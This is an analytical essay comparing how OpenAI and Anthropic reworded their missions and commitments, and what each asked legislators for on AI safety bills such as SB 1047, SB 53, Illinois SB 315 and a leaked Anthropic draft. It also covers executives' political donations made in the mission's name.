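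Parts of this reading are too strong. Ebrahim takes the Foundation's 26% stake to mean that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, but the Foundation still appoints every director of the company. OpenAI also mentioned safety elsewhere in its return for 2024. A few lines below the new mission, it explained that it had set up a safety committee because of the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", the phrase it had dropped from its mission.

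### The new sentence was not new

The mission wording that OpenAI adopted for 2024 is nearly identical to the opening of its 2018 Charter. In both, the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the only difference is that the Charter defines AGI. From 2018 until its 2024 tax return, OpenAI therefore used two mission statements, a short one for the public and a longer one for the tax authorities. It dropped the longer one in November 2025.

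This weakens the claim that OpenAI had just abandoned safety but does not refute it. In the next sentence of the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, and one of the Charter's four principles is about long-term safety. OpenAI copied the first sentence into its tax return without these references to safety, so someone who reads only the return does not learn that safety is part of how OpenAI understands its mission.

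The comparison also shows that OpenAI changed its language about money in public before it did so in its tax returns. The Charter never described the mission as unconstrained by a need for financial return. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would try to minimize conflicts of interest. It published the Charter about a year before it created a company for investors, but did not change the wording in its tax returns until more than six years after creating the company.

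OpenAI has not answered Ebrahim directly. The explanation that Gioino quotes comes from OpenAI's earlier case for restructuring, in a passage about its 2019 change from a laboratory into a startup. The company wrote that it had "rephrased" the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by building safe AGI and sharing the benefits. It argued that the words and the approach had changed "to serve the same goal". By OpenAI's own account, then, the new wording dates from the period when it first needed investors.

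OpenAI did not change the return until November 2025. This may have been an oversight, since people often copy last year's answer onto a form, but the filing suggests a more deliberate choice. OpenAI reported that an audit committee of independent directors had approved the return and that every director had received it before filing. The return covers 2024, when limits on investors' profits were still in place, and OpenAI described those limits in one of its schedules. It therefore applied the wording it wanted after the restructuring to a year when the old structure still existed.

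Willison points out that the mission line carries some legal weight, because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. A shorter line leaves them less to check. They could once have asked whether OpenAI was distributing the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly" as possible. That demanding standard was removed in the same edit as the word "safely" but has attracted much less attention.

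### A closed team and new principles

A few months after the restructuring, OpenAI closed the team responsible for promoting its mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other jobs. The column disclosed that its author's partner works at Anthropic, but other outlets repeated the report. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reported that Achiam described his new role as helping to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

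OpenAI's team for promoting its mission existed for roughly the period in which the company's structure was in dispute. OpenAI announced the team's leader just before the 2024 funding round and closed the team about three months after the new structure took effect. This timing fits the suspicion that the team was there to reassure people, but it also fits an ordinary reorganization, and the team's seven people were a tiny part of a company of OpenAI's size. Promoting the mission is also a different job from deciding whether a model is safe to release. To judge what OpenAI lost by closing the team, we would need to know of a decision the team had changed.

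Altman's April 2026 statement of principles had more effect on what OpenAI says it will do. Harvey's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* (2026) lists the five principles as democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter's four headings were broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Safety no longer has its own heading, although Altman still discusses it. Kashmir Reader's *Sam Altman has five new principles for OpenAI* (2026) notes that the company was by then worth over $800 billion and competing hard with rivals it had once promised to help.

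heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new document as more political than the Charter and more concerned with the present. The headline is slightly wrong, because OpenAI left its mission sentence alone and rewrote the principles that explain it. For policy, those principles matter more than the sentence, as Altman's appeal to universal prosperity in defense of data centers shows.

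### Anthropic kept its purpose and changed its promise

Anthropic's legal purpose has changed much less than OpenAI's, and Willison called its documents "much less interesting." The newer wording, about humanity's long-term benefit, is vaguer than the 2021 list of cultural, social and technological improvements, but it puts more weight on the distant future, which suits a company that worries about catastrophe. Neither version mentions money or promises restraint, so the change did not remove a limit on the company. Anthropic kept the newer wording as it grew from a startup into a public company.

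Anthropic put its commitments to restraint in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have in place as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its 2023 promise to pause development unilaterally if those safeguards fell behind. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it has promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

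Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety later included the change among its reasons for calling Anthropic unsafe.

The weakness in Anthropic's argument is that it had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause alone matters only when others keep going, so Anthropic gave up the promise because of the very situation it was made for. Its defenders can reply that the promise was partly meant to set an example, which Anthropic hoped other developers would match and governments would turn into law. Once that hope faded and Anthropic no longer intended to honor the promise, leaving it in place would have misled the public. This is a good reason to announce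 the change, but it does not show that the new policy is as safe as the old one.

Anthropic dropped the pause promise in the same month that it raised $30 billion, which suggests that investors' expectations may have mattered. But in that month it also refused the Pentagon's contract term, which a company concerned only with revenue would have accepted. One difference is how much Anthropic stood to lose. The Pentagon agreement was small beside its revenue, whereas a pause in development could have threatened the whole company. Anthropic may accept some losses for its principles, but the potential loss from a pause may have been too large.

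Both versions of the policy are compatible with Anthropic's purpose of developing AI responsibly, but the change matters for its lobbying. Anthropic was previously prepared to pause by itself, which required no help from governments. It will now stop only if others do, so a pause depends on the rules it asks governments to make for everyone.

### Which moved first

The mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns mostly changed after its business did. OpenAI removed the language about openness after it had taken on investors, and the language about financial return only after it had finished restructuring. The Charter is the main exception, since its looser wording about money came before the for-profit company. The word "safely" seems to have followed a separate pattern. OpenAI added it during rapid commercial growth and removed it with the rest of the old text.

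The broad missions hardly changed. OpenAI has opened its Charter with the same sentence since 2018, and Anthropic has kept its purpose clause through a stock market listing. This stability is weak evidence that the missions steer the companies, because a sentence about benefiting humanity is compatible with almost any business, and neither company had much reason to change it. The commitments that did change were specific and potentially expensive: to seek no financial return, to share plans openly, to stop and help a rival, and to pause. This pattern fits the critics' view better than the developers', though the developers would answer that they had learned how much the work costs and how fast their rivals move.

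These dates are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI has had a funding round, a new structure or a major product in almost every year since 2018, so nearly any edit to the mission would fall close to one of them. It also files a tax return only once a year, long after the events it covers, so new wording will tend to appear after a business change even if the board reconsidered the mission first.

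The timing of these changes also can't show why a company made them. Suppose one chief executive reluctantly concludes that the mission requires billions of dollars, restructures the company, and then corrects its mission statement so that nobody is misled. Another wanted the money all along and rewrites the statement once it has served its purpose. Both would make the same changes on the same dates. Drafts, board minutes and private messages from before each change could help distinguish the two, particularly if they showed someone proposing the new wording and explaining its purpose.

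## What the developers ask for when a bill would cost them

Rewording a mission statement costs a company almost nothing, but a bill can bring audits, delays and fines. A developer's requests to legislators are therefore better evidence of whether it follows its mission than the wording of the mission itself. Each case raises four questions: what the rule required, what it would have cost the developer, what the developer asked for, and which words from its mission it used in asking.

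Public letters and speeches answer many of these questions, but a company's private lobbying can differ from its public position. Outsiders have seen only a few private papers, which came from a journalist's request or a leak.

### Licenses in Washington, relief in Brussels

In May 2023 Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He described OpenAI as a company controlled by a nonprofit, with its work driven by its mission and Charter. The senators had no bill in front of them, so nobody could work out whether licensing would hurt or help OpenAI. It might have delayed the company's next model, or it might have kept out new competitors, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. Altman did ask the senators to spare startups and open-source developers.

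Europe already had a draft AI Act, which placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as documentation and human oversight. Some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk whatever people used them for. Time magazine obtained a 2022 OpenAI white paper and reported in June 2023 that the company had argued against that classification. The text the European Parliament approved that month left out the blanket classification and gave the makers of such models a shorter list of duties. Altman had said in May that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he took the remark back within days.

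OpenAI wrote the white paper months before Altman testified, so critics oversimplify when they describe this, as they often do, as asking for regulation in public while fighting it in private. The two requests are also compatible, since someone can want licenses for a few very capable systems and still think it wrong to class every general-purpose model with medical devices. But OpenAI was supporting a law that did not exist while asking for relief from one that was about to bind it.

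### California's SB 1047

In 2024 both companies took positions on the same California bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for an outside audit every year. An early version would also have let the state sue a developer before any harm occurred.

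That July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies liable after a catastrophe instead of enforcing standards beforehand, and it wanted legislators to drop a planned new state agency. Legislators made many of the changes. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. Lansing counts Anthropic as a public opponent of SB 1047 but leaves out the August letter.

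OpenAI opposed the amended bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced AI instead. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked Congress to require licenses, but Congress had not done so. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained Anthropic's caution in those years by arguing that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so a law from 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This is a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against letting the state act before a disaster, the part of SB 1047 most likely to burden Anthropic in an ordinary year. Still, Anthropic eventually gave the bill lukewarm approval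 when silence would have been easier, while OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

### The AI Action Plan and SB 53

In March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The administration wasn't proposing a specific rule, so both could describe the policies they wanted. OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange for developers' voluntary cooperation with federal testing. It also wanted a secure legal right to train models on copyrighted work. It wrote less about humanity as a whole than about "democratic AI" and the danger that the Chinese Communist Party would win the AI race. Anthropic, which didn't ask for preemption, asked the government to build up its capacity to test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips, and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027.

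Preemption would have lowered OpenAI's costs. Most of what Anthropic asked for would have helped Anthropic too, since it needs electricity and competes with Chinese developers. But Anthropic wanted the government to get better at examining its products, whereas OpenAI presented cooperation with such examinations as its half of a bargain.

Later that year, when Amodei argued publicly against a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, his critics thought he had understated what the states were planning. The magazine Reason quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said that leading state proposals included audits, liability and even criminal penalties, so the real choice was between a federal transparency law and "intrusive state regimes". Another critic, Matthew Mittelsteadt, thought fifty transparency laws could make models harder to understand. If they were right, Amodei was defending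 rules that would cost Anthropic more than he admitted, which is evidence that he was sincere but not that his judgment was good.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European commitments. The law firm Akerman notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, gave the state a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing such frameworks, so SB 53 added little to their costs. Anthropic's endorsement is consistent with a sincere mission, but also with a wish to look responsible at little expense. OpenAI's request is more revealing, because the company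 sought relief even from a light rule.

### Illinois and Massachusetts

By mid-2026 OpenAI had changed its approach to the states. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* described a strategy in which key states would pass uniform laws to create a national framework without Congress. In its June agenda, OpenAI endorsed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei lists all three among the laws Anthropic helped pass.

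SB 315 goes further than the other two because it requires audits. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, report on each new model before deploying it, and pay independent auditors every year. Capitol News Illinois reported that the Illinois Senate passed the bill overwhelmingly. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected that the auditing profession could not meet the demand by January 2028, when audits would begin.

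OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315's audit requirement, which part of their own industry called impossible. But the auditor checks whether a company has followed a framework it wrote itself. The rule is most burdensome for developers that promised a lot, and a developer can reduce the burden by promising less.

A proposal in the Massachusetts senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagreed with the other big companies over the proposal. The split is consistent with Anthropic's published position, because the company had been calling for mandatory outside testing since June.

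The Massachusetts and Illinois rules differ in what they could reveal as well as in frequency. A bad audit in Illinois would show that a company had broken its own rules, but a bad evaluation in Massachusetts would show that its product was dangerous, which customers and investors are likely to care about more. OpenAI seems to have supported only the first kind of outside scrutiny. Anthropic's position is harder, though not impossible, to explain by its interests. It had begun inviting evaluators in voluntarily, so a legal duty might burden it less than its rivals.

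### OpenAI's agenda and its "speed limits"

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) accompanied the June agenda and set out the federal law the company wanted. Congress would build on the three state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. In the agenda, OpenAI added that CAISI should be required to evaluate the most capable models, and that it should create a system of independent assessors and watch for recursive self-improvement. Once in force, the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

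What a testing requirement costs a developer depends largely on what happens when a model fails. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment. This is a retreat from Altman's 2023 testimony, which called for an agency that could withdraw licenses. Such an agency could stop a product, but one that can only evaluate has to rely on publicity or on powers from some other law.

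OpenAI accepted more binding rules elsewhere in the agenda. To protect teenagers, it supported age checks, regular risk assessments, independent audits, and limits on targeted advertising to minors and on the sale of personal data. These rules would restrict how a consumer product with a huge free audience can make money. It also asked states to make data centers pay the extra electricity costs they create. Both subjects were already politically dangerous for the company, so accepting rules may have been the easiest way to avoid harsher ones. Parents and people living near data centers might not mind that motive, since the protection would be the same.

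When a proposal threatened its own value, OpenAI was much less specific. In the week of the agenda, Altman was due to discuss Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the equity of the leading AI developers for a national wealth fund. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $426 billion at its $852 billion valuation. OpenAI's agenda mentions public wealth funds as part of "a more ambitious workforce and economic transition agenda", but it doesn't say how large they should be or where the money would come from. Amodei was also vague. He suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for long-term income support, but only if job losses turned out to be large and permanent, and he named no rate. Universal prosperity is one of OpenAI's five principles and Anthropic's purpose is humanity's long-term benefit, yet neither company proposed how much of its own value it should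 give up for these goals.

The November proposal for speed limits has the same weakness so far. Neither the preview by VandeHei and Allen nor Lehane's comments to them included a speed, a way to measure it or an agency to enforce the limit. The preview described mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems that would "allow humans to keep their hands on the wheel", and Lehane said that AI "should be built by and for people".

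If Congress capped the computing power a developer could spend on letting AI run its own research, the cap would hurt whichever company had automated the most and help those behind it. A company's support for a particular cap would therefore reveal more about its priorities than its support for the phrase, which reveals almost nothing.

### Anthropic's June framework

About a week after OpenAI's agenda, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which would cost developers much more. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to Quartz (2026). In its introduction to the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic calls for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. Civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and depend on a company's global revenue,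 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

In his essay, Amodei compared the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei also wanted protections against political favoritism in decisions to block a model.

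He presented this as a change of mind that the evidence required. Anthropic had supported transparency laws because little was certain about the risks, and then its own Claude Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten computer security on a large scale. That account is coherent, and it also means that Anthropic began calling for a power to block models when it was about to become one of the most valuable companies in the world and had the most to lose from a blocked release. Of the two companies' public positions, this one runs most clearly against commercial interest.

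A skeptic can argue that Anthropic risked little by asking for such a law, because Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to give its proposals "substantial financial backing", but campaign spending does not show what the company would ultimately accept. Anthropic also asked Congress not to preempt state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

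The government then restricted some of Anthropic's new models in mid-June 2026. White House officials initially said they would allow a new release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Security experts thought that might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department partly restored access to one model, Mythos 5, on June 26. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticized the government for using powers not designed for frontier AI and for not giving the company due process.

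### The draft bill that leaked

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is the best available evidence of how a developer's private requests compare with its public ones. Many of its provisions are looser than those Anthropic requested in June.

| | Anthropic's public position, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
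|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| When the government can block a model | When it poses unacceptable risks in one of four areas | When it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
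| Who decides | The government, with protections against arbitrary decisions | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Because of the thresholds, officials could not use the power if they expected a model to enable cyberattacks causing $900 million in damage. They also could not easily use it if they thought the model would help somebody build a weapon two years later, because the danger would not be imminent.

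Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes some of the draft bill's remaining terms. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) made the most detailed case against the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would neither set any nor ever let Commerce do so. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

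Hashim's other main objection concerned the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would bar every other agency and official from doing so as well. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

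The preemption clause is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in Massachusetts. It would override state laws on outside evaluation, which the Massachusetts proposal would require. Anthropic may have publicly disagreed with OpenAI and Google over a state rule while circulating federal text that would probably have cancelled it. Hashim, who wanted Congress to go further than the FRONTIER Act, added that stronger state laws were imminent when the draft leaked.

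On a crude count of Hashim's comparison, the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act on three provisions and weaker on three. It had better provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research, but weaker ones on evaluators, blocking, and Commerce's power to set standards. Which was better overall depends almost entirely on how much weight the blocking power gets, because strong security rules are worth less if nobody can stop a model that breaks them.

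### Anthropic's defense and the promised rewrite

Anthropic first defended the draft bill through a spokesperson, who told Politico that it represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A few days later Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, published a longer reply. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

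Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared a draft with a small number of them. The draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legal language. He meant ideas such as those in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that called for developers to slow down.

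He then answered what he saw as the four main criticisms, including these three.

**Preemption.** Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard", and then narrowly. The draft left in place state laws on children and whistleblowers, as well as ordinary liability law. He promised to rewrite the clause so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a developer can shut a model down. He said the draft included preemption partly because some members of Congress will not vote for an AI law without it. That is probably true. LawAI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed.

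Cimino compared the court procedure for blocking a model to emergency powers over workplace safety and dangerous chemicals, and said that such a substantial power needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz objected that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while losing control of an advanced AI might be permanent. He also pointed out that officials can get a temporary restraining order on a workplace hazard without notifying the employer. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterward.

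Cimino said that Anthropic had copied the thresholds from California law and that they did not limit a company's liability or the government's other powers. He agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. The copying still matters because California uses the thresholds mainly to decide what companies must plan for and report, whereas Anthropic used them to decide when the government may act.

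On December 7, Amodei gave a different account. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said he had not read the text. He said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and his team had gone beyond its task by turning the concepts into a complete document. He admitted that the preemption language was too broad, said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and promised to join the company's lobbying personally in the coming months. He also defended his longer record, including work on a substitute for SB 1047 and support for tighter laws in several states.

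This is hard to reconcile with the October statement, in which Anthropic told Politico that Congress should act on the proposals. Amodei may not have read the draft, as he says. Chief executives don't read everything, and mission drift can build up through separate decisions by staff. But it would be unusual for him to miss a draft federal law on the company's central concern, and this explanation also does the least damage to his credibility. If it is true, nobody responsible for the mission checked the text before it went to Congress.

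### Why the draft was weaker

Hashim and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself. In Hashim's view, Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether it could enforce rules against everyone.

The June restrictions give Anthropic a better excuse than its critics admit. It had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and within days the administration restricted Anthropic's own models on terms that might have been impossible to meet. A sincere safety campaigner could conclude that officials would abuse such a power, and ask for a judge to be involved. The same reasoning might even explain why Commerce could not set standards, since a demand for unbreakable safeguards is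 in effect an impossible standard.

But fear of abuse does not explain why the text also lets evaluators certify themselves, or has a judge consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it. Those choices mostly benefit developers. Commercial interest, or careless drafting by people who saw the bill mainly from a developer's side, explains them better than a wish to write something Congress could pass, since the FRONTIER Act was stricter on evaluators and already had a Republican sponsor.

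After the leak, Anthropic's public position got stricter. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei said Anthropic had already started to follow some of these voluntarily. The essay is consistent with a company trying to repair its reputation before and after a stock market listing, and also with one whose critics had successfully held it to its own ideals. The rewritten bill will be better evidence. If it licenses evaluators and makes it easier to block a model, the criticism will have changed what Anthropic asks for as well as what it says.

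OpenAI has publicly moved in the same direction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a section on OpenAI's own wish to pace AI development. So far the two companies agree most on the proposals with the least legal text.

### How requests changed with their cost

In most of these cases, developers were more willing to support a strict rule when it was further from becoming law. Altman wanted licenses when no licensing bill existed. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from SB 53. Anthropic published an essay proposing a power to block models, then narrowed that power in a bill. Both companies currently favor speed limits with no specified numbers.

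Most of the exceptions are Anthropic's. It accepted an amended SB 1047 while the governor was still deciding, endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and opposed a federal ban on state rules even though the ban would have saved it money. It also took a different position from its main rivals in Massachusetts. OpenAI's clearest exceptions are its support for annual audits in Illinois and for strict rules on teenagers. The difference between the two companies is probably too consistent to be chance, but their mission statements are nearly the same, so they cannot be the cause. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, it drew its early staff from people who worry about catastrophe, and it sells mostly to businesses, which may value a reputation for caution. Any of these could explain why it tolerates more regulation.

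The companies also used their missions selectively. OpenAI put its mission at the front of its Senate testimony and June agenda, where it was offering something, but relied on innovation, jobs and competition with China when it was resisting something. Anthropic tends to speak of risk in both cases, so its language is more consistent, though its requests may not be. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue "to make a choice aligned with our mission". A month earlier, Cimino had defended the draft in ordinary lobbying terms such as "reasonable balance" and "meaningful standard".

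Anthropic looks worse than OpenAI on private lobbying partly because its draft leaked. Nobody has published the text that OpenAI's lobbyists gave to Congress in 2026. In 2023, by contrast, journalists obtained OpenAI's white paper. A fair comparison would need both companies' private papers on the same bill. Without them, the table compares only what each company is known to have asked for. Where a company did not rely on its mission, the last column gives the words it used instead.

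| Case | What the rule required | Cost to the developer | What the developer asked for | Mission words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2023 | A federal license for very capable AI (no bill existed) | Unknown | OpenAI proposed it | OpenAI's mission and Charter |
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Strict duties for "high-risk" systems | High if the label covered general-purpose models | OpenAI asked for a narrower label | Little evidence of any |
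| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, shutdown ability, yearly audits | Moderate to high | Anthropic asked for amendments, then cautiously approved; OpenAI opposed it | OpenAI: innovation and jobs; Anthropic: benefits against costs |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Nothing; a request for advice | None | OpenAI: preemption; Anthropic: federal testing and export controls | OpenAI: "democratic AI"; Anthropic: national security |
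| SB 53, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Low | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked for other commitments to count instead | Anthropic: safety and transparency; OpenAI: harmonized rules |
| SB 315 (Illinois), 2026 | Yearly outside audits of a company's own framework | Moderate | Both supported it | OpenAI: AGI that benefits all of humanity; Anthropic: public safety |
| Massachusetts proposal, 2026 | Outside risk evaluations every four months | Higher | Anthropic split from OpenAI and Google | Unknown |
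| Federal law, June 2026 | Testing of the most capable models | High if a failed test can stop a release | Anthropic: power to block; OpenAI: testing without that power, and preemption | OpenAI: its full mission; Anthropic: public safety |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Registered evaluators, blocking by court order | Lower than under its June proposal | Narrow blocking power and broad preemption; promised a rewrite | "Sensible policies" and a "reasonable balance" |
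| Speed limits, November 2026 | Slower development, by means not yet defined | Unknown | Both support the idea | OpenAI: AI "by and for people"; Anthropic: safety that keeps up with capabilities |

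## Election money and foundation grants given in the mission's name

A company that wants a particular law can help elect the people who will vote on it, or pay groups that argue for it. During the 2026 election cycle, OpenAI's president spent money on elections and Anthropic funded advocacy groups. Both justified the spending as a way to make AI good for everyone. Because the spending is large and publicly known, it is another way to see what a mission leads people to do.

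### Greg Brockman's donations

In August 2025 a group of technology executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. According to Fortune (2025), the network planned to spend $100 million on Democrats and Republicans friendly to the AI industry and to oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

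Leading the Future's largest backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the group $25 million in 2025, and the group said the couple would give the same amount in 2026. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, which was about a quarter of what it raised in the second half of 2025, according to figures in The Decoder. Trump cannot run for president again, so the gift was probably meant more to gain goodwill in the White House than to win him votes.

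Brockman explained the donations to Wired in February 2026. Wired reported that he considered the gifts to be "in service of OpenAI's founding mission", as quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. That is Wired's paraphrase, but Brockman's own words were similar. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, he calls AI the most impactful thing humanity has ever created and says that "making that benefit everyone" is what matters most. He also said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI.

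As with OpenAI's policy positions, the mission supports these gifts only when combined with another belief. In this case, the belief is that people will benefit more from AI if Congress regulates it lightly. Brockman may well believe that, but a donor who thought the public would reject AI without strict laws could have cited the same mission.

### OpenAI's statement that it was not involved

By May the donations were causing trouble for OpenAI. Wired reported that marketing agencies working on behalf of Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company had given neither group any money or other support.

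OpenAI went further in its June 1 statement on political advocacy, saying it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It said the Brockmans had acted "in a personal capacity", and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The statement also criticized groups that use astroturfing, meaning paid campaigns that imitate spontaneous public support, which readers could easily take as a reference to Build American AI.

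OpenAI's positions give some support to this separation. Two days after the statement, the company endorsed New York's RAISE Act in its policy agenda. At the time, Leading the Future was spending millions of dollars to keep Alex Bores, a co-author of that law, out of Congress. If OpenAI had been directing the group, it would have been paying to defeat a politician for passing a law it supported.

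Other evidence makes OpenAI and Leading the Future look less separate. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in the early conversations that led to the group, and Wired reported that he helped set it up. Lehane told Wired that he was not involved in its daily decisions and had given it no feedback since the launch. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) quotes the group's launch announcement, which described it as representing "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". The director of Build American AI also called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, but OpenAI denied being one. OpenAI and Leading the Future also want much the same thing on preemption, the issue that most divides the two networks.

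Officials may not have noticed the distinction. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington who talks to congressional offices, wrote that they routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, though this is only one person's account. Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter, explained that a company can share in the gratitude an executive's personal donation earns, but can say the executive acted alone if the donation causes embarrassment.

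Whether or not OpenAI planned this, Brockman's appeal to the mission made it easier. People can act on their employer's ideals without speaking for their employer, as a nurse might by giving to a public health campaign, but Brockman runs OpenAI with Altman and helps decide what its mission means in practice. If his donations served the mission, it is hard to see why the company wanted so much distance from them. If they did not, OpenAI's president had misdescribed its mission in a national magazine, and the company could have corrected him. In June it disowned Leading the Future's views but did not say whether the gifts served the mission.

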